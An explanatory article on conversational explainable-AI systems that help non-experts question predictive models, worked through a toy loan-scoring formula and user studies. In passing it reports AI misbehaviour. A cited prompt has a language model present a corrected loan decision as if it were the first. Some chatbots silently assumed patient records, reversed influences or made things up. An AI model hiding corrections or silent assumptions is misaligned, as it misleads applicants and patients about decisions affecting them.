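# Chatbots that explain and adjust predictive models for non-experts: how they work and what the evidence shows

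## What is a conversational explanation, and who needs one?

Banks, hospitals and employers use predictive models, which are programs that turn facts about a case into a score or a class, such as a credit score or a patient's risk of disease. A conversational explanation is an account of such a prediction that a person gets by asking questions over several turns, with each answer tailored to the question just asked. A static explanation, by contrast, is a chart, table or text that the reader sees once and cannot question. In current systems, people usually put their questions to a chatbot built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbot is separate from the predictive model it explains. Conversational explanation is part of explainable AI, the field of research that tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to people.

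Someone refused a bank loan because of a model's score may ask why the bank refused, why they were not approved when their neighbour was, what would happen if they earned more, and how to get a different answer next time. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) traces such questions to an older list by the researchers Lim and Dey: what, why, why not, what if and how to.

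European law now entitles people to answers to some of these questions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the EU's data protection regulation contained no binding right to an explanation. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that a person in that position is entitled to an explanation good enough to "understand and challenge" the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

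### One refusal, worked through

Suppose the bank's model is a formula with three inputs:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt share + 10 × clean history

Income is in thousands a year. Debt share is the percentage of income spent on debt repayments. Clean history is 1 for someone who has never missed a payment and 0 for anyone else. The bank approves applicants who score 0 or above. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt share of 30 and a clean history value of 0.7 (seven in ten have a clean record), and so scores 25 − 24 + 7 = 8. Our applicant has an income of 40, a debt share of 40 and a clean record, and so scores 20 − 32 + 10 = −2 and is refused.

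Few real models are as easy to read as the toy formula. A neural network may have millions of internal numbers, so researchers have devised methods for probing a model and producing a simpler description of it. A reader can check each method's output by hand on the toy formula.

A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, and those inputs vary independently of one another, each input's attribution is its weight × (this applicant's value − average value).

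| Input | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |
| Debt share | 40 | 30 | −0.8 × 10 = −8 |
| Clean history | 1 | 0.7 | 10 × 0.3 = +3 |

The contributions sum to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of −2 and the average score of 8. Lundberg and Lee require this of every attribution and call it local accuracy. The list therefore compares this applicant with the average one, and it doesn't show the 2 points missing for approval. If the average applicant had earned 35, the same income of 40 would have counted in our applicant's favour by 2.5 points, but the score and the refusal would have stayed the same.

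The sums get harder once inputs interact. Imagine that the bank takes a further 6 points from anyone with an income below 45 and a debt share above 35. Start from the average applicant and swap in our applicant's facts one at a time. If income goes in first, nothing extra happens, since the debt share is still 30; the 6 points come off only when the debt share goes in, and they count against debt. In the opposite order they count against income. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input bears half: income −8, debt −11, history +3, which leads from 8 to the new score of −8. (Strictly, SHAP averages the model's predictions over many applicants at each step; one average applicant is a simplification.)

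An applicant who wants to know what to do can use a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. Wachter and colleagues introduced it with the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Under the plain formula, our applicant is 2 points short. Cutting the debt share to 37.5 closes the gap (2.5 × 0.8 = 2), and so does raising income to 44 (4 × 0.5 = 2). Many combinations also work, such as an income of 42 with a debt share of 38.75. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal, but add that giving several different ones may help more, because some facts are harder to change than others.

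Their definition also holds every other input constant, but in practice changing one input may change others. Our applicant repays 16,000 a year, so raising their income to 44,000 would lower repayments from 40 to 36.4 per cent of income and bring the score to 2.9 instead of 0. An income of about 41,600 would have been enough. The counterfactual of 44,000 is therefore correct for the formula but overstates the pay rise the applicant needs.

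A "what if" question can be answered with a curve that plots an applicant's score as one input varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) named this the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Our applicant's curve for income is a straight line that rises half a point per thousand and crosses zero at 44. Averaging the curves of all applicants gives the older partial dependence plot, which shows how the average score changes with income. Here the average line has the same slope but lies 5 points higher, so it crosses zero at 34. If our applicant mistook it for their own curve, they would wrongly conclude that an income of 40 was enough.

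If a formula only adds up the separate effects of its inputs, all the individual curves have the same shape and differ only in height, as Goldstein and colleagues point out. With other formulas, the average of the curves can mislead badly. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input pushed the outcome up for half the cases and down, equally steeply, for the rest. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered, while the individual curves showed both slopes. Both kinds of plot share a weakness with the counterfactual above. When inputs are correlated, some points on the line may describe cases that could not occur, as Christoph Molnar warns in the textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*.

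### Why one chart is seldom enough

None of these methods covers everything a refused applicant wants to know. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) illustrates this with four questions about an application for a higher credit card limit.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most to this score? | yes | no | no |
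| Did this value help or hurt? | yes | no | no |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | no | no | yes |
| What change would reach the target score? | no | yes | yes |

They then interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewers showed one explanation at a time and asked each person all four questions. People mostly read the chart correctly when it contained the answer, but they rarely noticed when it didn't, and answered by guessing how the chart worked.

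The loan example shows how harmful such a guess can be. One interviewee saw three negative contributions, inferred that the values were too low and concluded that "we need to increase them". Our applicant's debt share contributed −8, so by the same reasoning the applicant should take on more debt.

Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones. If our applicant made the same assumption after being told only that an income of 44 would have been enough, they would blame income, even though debt lowered the score more. All nine ranked inputs by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. In the loan formula, clean history has the steepest curve, at 10 points per step, but it contributed least to this applicant's score.

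Nine people are too few to show how common each error is, but these counts do show that a person can read a chart correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. Putting all three charts on one screen did not reliably help, because people tended to settle on a favourite and use it for everything. The practical argument for conversation is that someone or something has to match each question to the right method. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) does this for a loan task, using SHAP for "why", a counterfactual method for "why not" and "how to", partial dependence for "how does this input matter in general", and a tool that reruns the model on altered facts for "what if". Matching alone may not be enough, however, because when Xuan and colleagues gave the same nine people a simple chatbot that fetched the right chart for each question, misreadings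 of the earlier chart often persisted.

### Who the non-experts are

A non-expert, in this field, is someone without training in machine learning, and the word covers people in quite different positions.

Some of the people who need an explanation are subject to the decision, such as loan applicants, job seekers and patients. To study what such people want to know, Schmude and colleagues recruited 24 people from a job agency and from an apartment complex with mostly retired residents. They described to each person either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Participants could ask a researcher anything they liked before deciding whether the system should go into use. They asked about the data and the system's specifications, but also about its context and use. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system,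 while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. A feature's contribution to a score, such as −8, does not tell an applicant why the bank uses a model at all.

Other people use a model to help them make decisions about someone else, as a loan officer does, and must decide whether to follow its score in each case. A study by He and colleagues put 306 people in roughly that position. Each judged whether a loan applicant was creditworthy, first alone and then with the model's prediction and some form of explanation. The researchers chose loans partly because most lay people know enough about them to form a view. This makes such experiments feasible, but it is unclear how far the results apply to professionals.

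Some subject experts, such as doctors or credit specialists, know little about machine learning. They can point out that a debt share of 40 per cent means something different for a student than for a pensioner, which neither the formula nor an attribution computed from it would show. This group overlaps with decision-makers, since a doctor who consults a risk model belongs to both.

### Understanding, acting and changing the model

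Wachter and colleagues gave three purposes for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help them understand it, contest it, and learn what would bring a better result in future. They put more emphasis on helping people act than on understanding for its own sake. A slightly different division is useful for chatbots and non-experts in general, because experiments measure its parts separately.

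Understanding a model means being able to say what it does. An applicant who understands the loan formula can work out that a debt share of 45 would have given a score of −6. But understanding the model doesn't ensure that people decide or act well. The applicant may know that 37.5 is the figure to reach but lack the money to reach it, so whether an explanation leads to a useful step, called its actionability, needs its own test. A loan officer may understand the formula and still follow it in every case, including those where it is wrong. Researchers measure that kind of reliance separately. The formula also doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

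For the third aim, changing the model, information passes from the person to the model instead of the other way round. Suppose the credit specialist argues that a clean record deserves 12 points instead of 10. Our applicant's score becomes 20 − 32 + 12 = 0, and the bank approves the loan even though the applicant's circumstances haven't changed. The bank also approves other applicants whom nobody in the conversation has considered, so changing the model requires checks that answering one applicant does not.

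### Where the idea of dialogue came from

The case for explaining through dialogue predates today's chatbots. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list. They also treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the speaker considers what the listener already believes. In one experiment he describes, participants read a police report about a man charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to someone else. They picked causes they thought the listener didn't know.

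A printed chart cannot make that adjustment. Its designer may respond by including everything, but Miller also reports experiments in which people predicting a student's grades gave less weight to hours of study when they were also given irrelevant facts about the student. All this evidence comes from people explaining things to people, and applying it to machines depends on the argument that users will expect the same of them. Miller's claim was about interaction, which he did not think had to be in words, so a clickable picture might also provide it.

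*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of demand for conversational explanations, from interviews with 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers about the explanations they used at work. When asked what was missing, 24 of the 26 said they wanted some form of interactive dialogue, and 24 wanted to be told how accurate an explanation was. Seventeen thought the system, rather than the user, should choose the explanation method. All 26 already used SHAP or a similar tool, so they were not typical of people such as refused loan applicants. They were also describing what they wanted rather than evaluating a product they had tried.

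In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) sketched a conversational agent that would give a small piece of explanation at each turn and wait for the next question. The finished dialogue would then serve as corrective feedback for improving the model. By then, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) already had a working system that answered questions about tabular data, which they described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* and tried out with health workers.

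## How does a chatbot find out why another model made a prediction?

The language model behind a chatbot may contain a lot of general information about lending, but it doesn't contain this bank's formula. Anything it tells the applicant about the formula is a guess unless code has run the formula and passed the result to the model. Chatbots get this result in different ways, which can be compared by looking at how they handle the refused applicant's question, "Would I be approved if I earned more?"

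The answer is yes under the loan formula if income is at least 44 and the debt share stays at 40 per cent. The question doesn't include a figure, so the chatbot has to ask for one, assume one or search for the lowest income that makes the answer yes. Researchers have tried five designs that divide the work differently between ordinary code and a language model.

| Design | What code computes | What a language model generates |
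|---|---|---|
| Query translation | The new score, and the sentence reporting it | The query |
| Tool calling | The new score | The choice of tool and its inputs, and usually the sentence reporting the result |
| Narrative | An attribution for the original application | The prose, including any remark about a higher income |
| Free answer | Nothing in response to the question | The whole reply |
| Self-explanation | Nothing | The loan decision and the reply |

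### Translating the question into a query

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues built in 2022, answers a question in three steps. A small language model, called the parser, translates the question into a query language with two dozen operations. An execution engine runs the query on the predictive model. The dialogue engine then puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

Suppose the applicant asks about earning 5,000 more. The query selects the applicant's record, raises income by 5 and requests a prediction. The engine computes 22.5 − 32 + 10 = 0.5, and a template reports that the model predicts approval with income increased by 5. Because the template writes the answer, the language model cannot misreport the score, and the only mistake it can make is to write the wrong query.

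To limit that risk, TalkToModel builds a grammar from the names and values in the bank's own data, and blocks the parser from writing anything outside it. For each new dataset, the parser also needs training on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries, which the system generates from templates. The grammar guarantees that every query will run, but a query may still not match what the person meant.

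Slack and colleagues tested the parser on questions that crowd workers had reworded. The best version produced exactly the right query for 63.5 per cent of questions about credit, 66.4 per cent about reoffending and 76.8 per cent about diabetes. On queries that combined operations in ways not found in its training data, its accuracy was between 24 and 51 per cent. Exact matching is a strict test, since a query that is written differently but has the same effect counts as an error.

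*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot misreading a question. A user asked TalkToModel what it would predict for a patient with a glucose level of 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" The system left glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. With glucose at 105, the correct prediction was no diabetes. The system calculated correctly, but from the wrong values. Its reply stated both values, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake.

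A "why" question involves a further choice, because different attribution methods can produce different lists for the same prediction. TalkToModel computes several, using SHAP and four settings of an older method called LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. It then tests each list by adding random noise to the inputs ranked highest and measuring

average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k inputs)|

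where f is the predictive model and x is the applicant's record. The system adds up this figure for k = 1, 2 and so on, up to half the number of inputs, and uses the list with the highest total. The reasoning is that disturbing an important input should move the prediction more.

In the loan formula, one point of noise in the debt share moves the score by 0.8, and one point in income moves it by 0.5, so a list that ranks debt above income does better on the test. That order is right for our applicant. For someone with a low income and an average debt share of 30, SHAP gives debt a contribution of zero and ranks income first, but a list with debt first still does better on the test. The test measures how steeply the score changes with each input, not how much each input contributed to this person's score.

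The original user study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard for the diabetes model. Forty-five healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals answered five questions with each. Seventy-three per cent of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Eighty-five per cent of the professionals found TalkToModel easier, but only 54 per cent expected to prefer it in future.

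The healthcare workers also did better with the chatbot, answering 86 per cent of the questions and getting 92 per cent of those right, against 75 and 66 per cent with the dashboard. If unanswered questions count as failures, they got about 79 per cent right with the chatbot and 49 per cent with the dashboard. Nearly half of their total mistakes came from two dashboard questions about the most important inputs for one patient, which took several steps to look up. The study showed that a chatbot could make facts about a model easier to find, though at the time each new dataset required a newly trained parser.

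### Letting a language model choose the tools

Newer systems use tool calling, also known as function calling, instead of the special query language. Developers give a general-purpose language model a list of functions, with a description of what each does and which inputs it takes. The language model outputs the name of a function and its inputs, and ordinary code runs the function. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built has a dozen such functions, including the one our applicant needs, which recomputes a prediction after specified changes.

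In SimXAI, the language model first decides whether a question needs a tool. If so, it picks one of 11 functions and takes the inputs from the question or from earlier in the conversation. If a required input is missing, it asks the user for it. Code then runs the function, and the language model puts the result into words.

The applicant's question can reasonably be read in two ways. The chatbot might ask how much more income they have in mind, rerun the formula with an income of 45 and reply that the bank would approve. It could also call the function that searches for a change leading to approval, which doesn't need a figure from the applicant.

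The language model can make errors at three points. It may skip the tools and answer from general knowledge, which amounts to guessing when the prediction comes from a bank's private formula. It may call the wrong function or supply the wrong inputs. It may also misreport a correct result.

Nguyen and colleagues measured part of this with a fairly small language model (8 billion parameters). It chose the right function for 86 per cent of 462 single questions, and for 92.5 and 96 per cent of questions in two small sets of longer, artificial conversations. These figures count only the choice of function, so a call with the right function but the wrong income would still count as correct. In a separate test on 71 questions, the final wording was true to the tool's output 93.6 per cent of the time for one topic and 91.5 per cent for the other. Both steps must go right to produce a correct answer,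 so if errors in the two steps were independent, roughly four in five single questions would get one.

The same researchers then replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with their own, keeping the predictive model and the explanation methods the same. Thirty lay people used both versions to answer questions about the diabetes model. They got 92 per cent right with the new version and 59 per cent with the original, or 84 and 53 per cent if "unable to answer" counts as wrong. The gain therefore came from handling language better.

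The 59 per cent is far below the 92 per cent that healthcare workers achieved with TalkToModel in 2022. The newer test had different participants and deliberately included the kind of follow-up questions that TalkToModel misreads, such as asking about "it" after naming an input. Both studies mostly asked people to retrieve facts, such as a patient's prediction or its most important input.

A language model can make mistakes when it puts a result into words, and developers can avoid this by showing the result to the user directly. In the Explainability Assistant, the language model writes the function calls and a short statement of what it is about to do. The heart disease version in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) never sends the results back to the language model. Code puts them into templates on the user's screen. This keeps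 patient records away from the outside company that runs the language model, and it prevents the language model from altering a number. But the language model cannot interpret the result for the user or notice that a call has gone wrong. One participant who had asked for the single most important factor complained of getting ranked tables.

The first version of the Assistant explained a model that forecasts a building's energy use. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of four language models mapped 94 per cent of 100 test questions to exactly the right calls, while the other three scored between 74 and 91 per cent across two such tests. The paper compares the 94 per cent with TalkToModel's 76.8 per cent, but the Assistant was tested on different questions and used much newer language models. The paper credits the improvement to both the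 design and the better language models, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Only three people, all energy specialists, tried that version. Together they got 15 out of 15 answers right with the chatbot and 14 out of 15 with a dashboard. All three gave the chatbot the highest rating for ease of use. However, they had all used the dashboard first, so they had already practised when they tried the chatbot.

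The heart disease version was given a harder test of 343 conversational turns, some of which lacked necessary information or asked for something the system could not do. Six language models got between 72 and 90 per cent of the turns entirely right. Some of them did worst on the 34 turns that, like our applicant's question, lacked a required input. The models handled between 50 and 91 per cent of those turns correctly. Two models sometimes defaulted to patient number 0 or 1 without telling the user.

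A loan chatbot that did the same could give opposite answers to one question. If it assumed, without telling the user, that "more" meant 1,000 more, the score would be −1.5 and the answer would be no. If it assumed 5,000 more, the answer would be yes.

Caution also has a drawback, because a chatbot that rarely assumes anything will sometimes ask for what the user has already said. The model with the best overall score, a version of Google's Gemma 4, handled 87 per cent of the turns that conflicted with the earlier conversation, compared with 13 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But it carried over needed details from earlier turns 71 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for Gemini.

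Barbu and colleagues also ran a user study, with Gemini as the language model. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds and excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or of taking part only for the money. When asked for the strongest factor in one patient's prediction, four of the remaining five answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that matters most across all patients. But the chatbot also confused one person, who named Gemini when asked what kind of model made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two may trust or doubt the wrong model.

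Other systems route questions differently. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a language model that matches questions about medical images to specialised explanation programs. KnowThyself, a 2025 system for examining language models, picks its programs by how similar their descriptions are to the question. ECHO, another 2025 tool-calling system, relies on the user to have the language model try again until the answer is satisfactory. But users who ask a question probably don't already know the correct answer, and Nguyen and colleagues object that a plausible one will usually satisfy them whether or not it accurately describes the model.

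### Rewriting a finished explanation

In the narrative design, code first computes an attribution, and the language model then turns it into a paragraph. The research systems Explingo and XAIstories work this way. For our applicant, the attribution is −5 for income, −8 for debt share and +3 for clean history. It doesn't include a result for a higher income, because nobody has run the formula on one.

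The prompt may lead the language model to fill that gap. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by a credit-risk service. It contains the probability of default, the borrower's details and the four strongest influences on the prediction, each with its direction and size. The language model is told to write two or three sentences that state the risk, compare the case with typical patterns and make a recommendation. Unlike the influences, the recommendation doesn't come from a calculation, since the service has not tested what would happen if the borrower followed it.

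The chatbot can misreport even the computed part of an explanation. The study's audit found explanations that reversed the direction of an influence, although the prompt had stated it. Our applicant, for example, could be told that a clean record had counted against them.

Such mistakes are easier to catch here than in free conversation because the original table is available for comparison. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. If a draft called income the main reason for our applicant's refusal, the checker would report a rank error, since debt contributed more. It would not check a recommendation to earn more, because the table has no entry to compare it with.

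A chatbot can also answer questions about an attribution that has already been computed. Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, built one for a model that predicts the condition of batteries. The user uploads a battery's data, and code computes the prediction and its SHAP values and adds both to the prompt with every question. The language model, a version of Llama 2 further trained on texts about batteries and SHAP, then answers freely. A new prediction requires a new upload, so in the loan case the applicant would have to submit an altered application to get a computed answer. Otherwise, the chatbot would base its answer on the old figures.

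The developers report that the chatbot sometimes made things up. In an online survey, 61 people rated its explanation higher than a SHAP chart and higher than the reply of the same language model without the extra training. They saw screenshots, always starting with the chart. They rated them on clarity, interpretability and effort, and a wrong explanation can score well on all three.

### Answering without a new calculation

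Our applicant's question appears almost word for word in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), in an illustrative conversation about a refused loan. The system has SHAP values of −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. When asked "What if I had a higher income?", it replies that the value for income would "likely be less negative or even positive" and that the outcome would still depend on other factors. The reply is sensible, but it would apply to nearly any applicant at any bank. The exchange includes no new prediction, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would change the decision.

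A more capable language model might use the attribution to estimate how much more income the applicant needs, and it could succeed if the scoring formula is simple. Our applicant's income is 10,000 below average and contributed −5 points, which suggests half a point per thousand. The score is 2 points short, so the estimate is 4,000, which is correct.

With the extra rule from the earlier example, which takes off 6 points when income is below 45 and the debt share is above 35, the score is −8 and income's contribution is also −8. The same reasoning gives 0.8 points per thousand and a required income of 50. But at an income of 45 the rule no longer applies, and the score jumps to 0.5. A chatbot relying on the estimate would tell the applicant that they need 10,000 more in income, when 5,000 would be enough. It could show every step of its arithmetic and still be wrong, because the attribution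 doesn't show where the rule stops applying. Running the model once with an income of 45 would have shown that the smaller rise was enough.

In the extreme case, the language model has no attribution to work from. For one comparison, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) simply prompts GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to state which inputs are important for a task. A loan applicant who pastes a refusal letter into a general chatbot gets much the same kind of answer. The reply may accurately describe how banks tend to lend, but it can match this bank's formula only by coincidence.

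### When the language model is the predictor

In the remaining design, the language model reads the application, makes the decision and explains it, without a separate predictive model. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind. The prompt gives a language model a borrower's details and requests a short explanation, followed by a rating of the risk of default from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

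*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanation of its own prediction is not necessarily accurate, even though the same model produced both. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the prediction, without information about how that process reached the prediction, so the explanation is just more text that fits the text before it.

The explanation an applicant receives can differ greatly from how the model reached its decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt in which the language model is told that its earlier loan decision was wrong and must decide again. The prompt requires the message to the applicant to read as though this were the first evaluation, so the applicant would not learn that the correction had played any part in the decision.

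If our applicant asks such a system about a higher income, it may reply that it would approve them at 45,000. This reply predicts the system's own behaviour, so anyone with access can check it by submitting the altered application in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on a large scale in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven language models to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 from age and education alone. They collected predictions for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They then asked each model for a change that would have flipped its prediction.

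With no further instruction, the models usually gave a change that worked but was larger than necessary. In a task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the data allowed in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest one that was too small. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact minimum only 15 per cent of the time.

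The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task. In 30 samples of one model's written reasoning, they also found that the model never tried to predict its own response and treated the decision as another system's. They note that ordinary training never rewards a language model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

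A self-explanation can still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has an observer predict a language model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer, and finds that the explanations improve the predictions. This is easier than naming the exact income at which a refusal becomes an approval. An explanation that mentions income may help an observer guess that a large rise would matter without helping them find the threshold.

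Training may also improve this ability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the measured results of thousands of edits to the models' prompts. The models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

The researchers obtained those results by rerunning the language model. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The suspected cause was two misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output varies, and even deleting a comma can change it, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns.

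A bank that used a language model to decide on loans could answer our applicant in the same way. It would submit the application 30 times with an income of 40 and 30 times with an income of 45, then compare the number of approvals. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the changed case instead of asking the model about it.

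## Can a chatbot give causes and context that a chart leaves out?

A chart of feature attributions shows our applicant that a debt share of 40 per cent took 8 points off the score, but not why a bank would care about debt. A language model can supply a reason, for example that someone with large repayments has little left over when the car breaks down. The loan formula only subtracts 0.8 points for each percentage point of debt share, and contains nothing about cars or emergencies. The reason may well be true, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge, not from the predictive model.

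People use the word "because" for several kinds of claim, and each needs different support.

| Meaning of "because" | Answer for our applicant | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the model's score | Compared with the average applicant, debt share took off 8 points and income took off 5 | Rerunning the formula with other inputs |
| What would change the outcome in the world | A pay rise to about 41,600 would be enough for approval | Knowing how a pay rise affects the other inputs |
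| What makes the decision seem reasonable | Large repayments leave little for emergencies | Nothing in the formula |

Experts mix these up too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings that have appeared in published research. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Our applicant would then lose 8 points for each extra percentage point of debt share, ten times the true figure. Another is that the input with the larger attribution matters more for the outcome being predicted, here whether people repay their loans. An attribution describes the model, and reading it as a cause in the world requires a separate causal model.

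### When changing one input changes another

The counterfactual of 44,000 overstates the pay rise our applicant needs, because their repayments of 16,000 a year would take up a smaller share of a larger income. The counterfactual keeps their debt share at 40 per cent, which on an income of 44,000 would mean taking on more debt and increasing their repayments to 17,600.

If repayments stay the same, the debt share is 1,600 ÷ income (with income in thousands), and the formula becomes

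score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × (1,600 ÷ income) + 10

The score reaches zero at an income of about 41.6 thousand (20.8 − 30.8 + 10 = 0). Near an income of 40 thousand, each extra thousand adds half a point directly and about 0.8 points by lowering the debt share. So more than half of the benefit of a pay rise comes through the debt share, which the counterfactual holds fixed.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make the general argument with a similar case in *Algorithmic Recourse*. A bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short, and the counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. But if the applicant saves 30 per cent of any pay rise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the $10,000 rise adds $3,000 to savings, which counts five times.

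Linked inputs can also make a counterfactual too optimistic. Suppose our applicant borrows to pay for a course that leads to a job paying 44,000, and repayments rise to 19,000 a year. The debt share is now 43.2 per cent and the score is about −2.5, slightly worse than before. The bank still refuses the loan, even though the applicant has reached the income in the counterfactual.

Karimi and colleagues propose calculating the effect of an action with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact depends on others. In our case, we first work out the repayments, 16,000, from the applicant's present income and debt share. We then set income to a new value, recompute the debt share and run the formula on the result. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the inputs named in a counterfactual is generally certain to produce the predicted case only if those inputs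 don't affect any others.

The method depends on the right equations. Income and debt share are linked by definition, so the only uncertainty there is whether repayments will stay the same. The 30 per cent savings rate is an assumption about behaviour, but an applicant who spent the whole rise would still be $15,000 short at a salary of $85,000.

### Approval and repayment

Even a correct forecast of the bank's decision doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan. A German credit dataset from the 1970s, which researchers often use to test explanations, records whether each applicant has a telephone. If telephone owners repaid more often, a model trained on the data might give points for having one. Getting a telephone would then raise an applicant's score without making them more able to repay.

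In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found in two experiments that explanations can encourage people to overlook this difference. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Everyone considered nine factors, including a degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI, and another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group learned this too and also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

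People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes as a way to earn more. But their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. The effect was small, and it didn't appear for having a degree or for choosing between public and private employers, both of which people already believed affected pay. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study shows how people interpret such explanations, but not how often real systems produce misleading ones.

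In the second experiment, with 271 people, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not causes. The note brought their willingness to recommend the changes down to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. A chatbot could easily include a similar sentence.

### What a defensible answer needs

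To make a claim about the model's score, the chatbot only needs to rerun the model with changed inputs and state what it held fixed. That is the debt share for the figure of 44,000 and repayments for the figure of 41,600.

Rerunning the model can't show whether paying off debt would make the applicant less likely to default. That requires a causal model of borrowing or data from an experiment. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a cautious chatbot that has only correlations should admit that they don't establish a cause, name a specific obstacle to establishing one, and suggest what would help overcome it. Here, the obstacle might be that people who pay off debt early are more careful with money anyway. A bank could find out more by offering lower repayments to a random selection of borrowers and comparing their default rate with that of the rest.

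### What a language model can add

Units are the simplest thing a chatbot can add. In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), the prompt lists a house's living area as 2,090 and its SHAP contribution as 16,382.07, and notes that the model predicts house prices. The language model then writes that 2,090 square feet of living space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price.

Normal ranges help people judge whether a value is high or low, but a language model can state them reliably only if it is given the data. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) put the averages for approved applicants in the prompt. One resulting narrative, for a refused applicant, described their 48-month loan as much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

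This comparison is useful, but a SHAP value is relative to the average for all applicants, which is 30 per cent for debt share. If approved applicants averaged 25 per cent, the gap would be 15 percentage points and the difference in score would be 12 points. A narrative that gave the 15-point gap beside the attribution of −8 would mix two comparisons.

A language model can also point out links between inputs. For example, it may note that a pay rise lowers the debt share and ask whether the applicant's repayments would stay the same. This may be the most valuable addition, because code can then run the formula on the linked values and check the result.

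Reasons are harder to check, and writing an explanation as a narrative encourages the chatbot to include them. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, treat cause and effect as one of four defining properties of a narrative, along with continuous structure, fluency and varied vocabulary. An attribution contains no cause-and-effect account beyond its score, so the language model has to get one from elsewhere.

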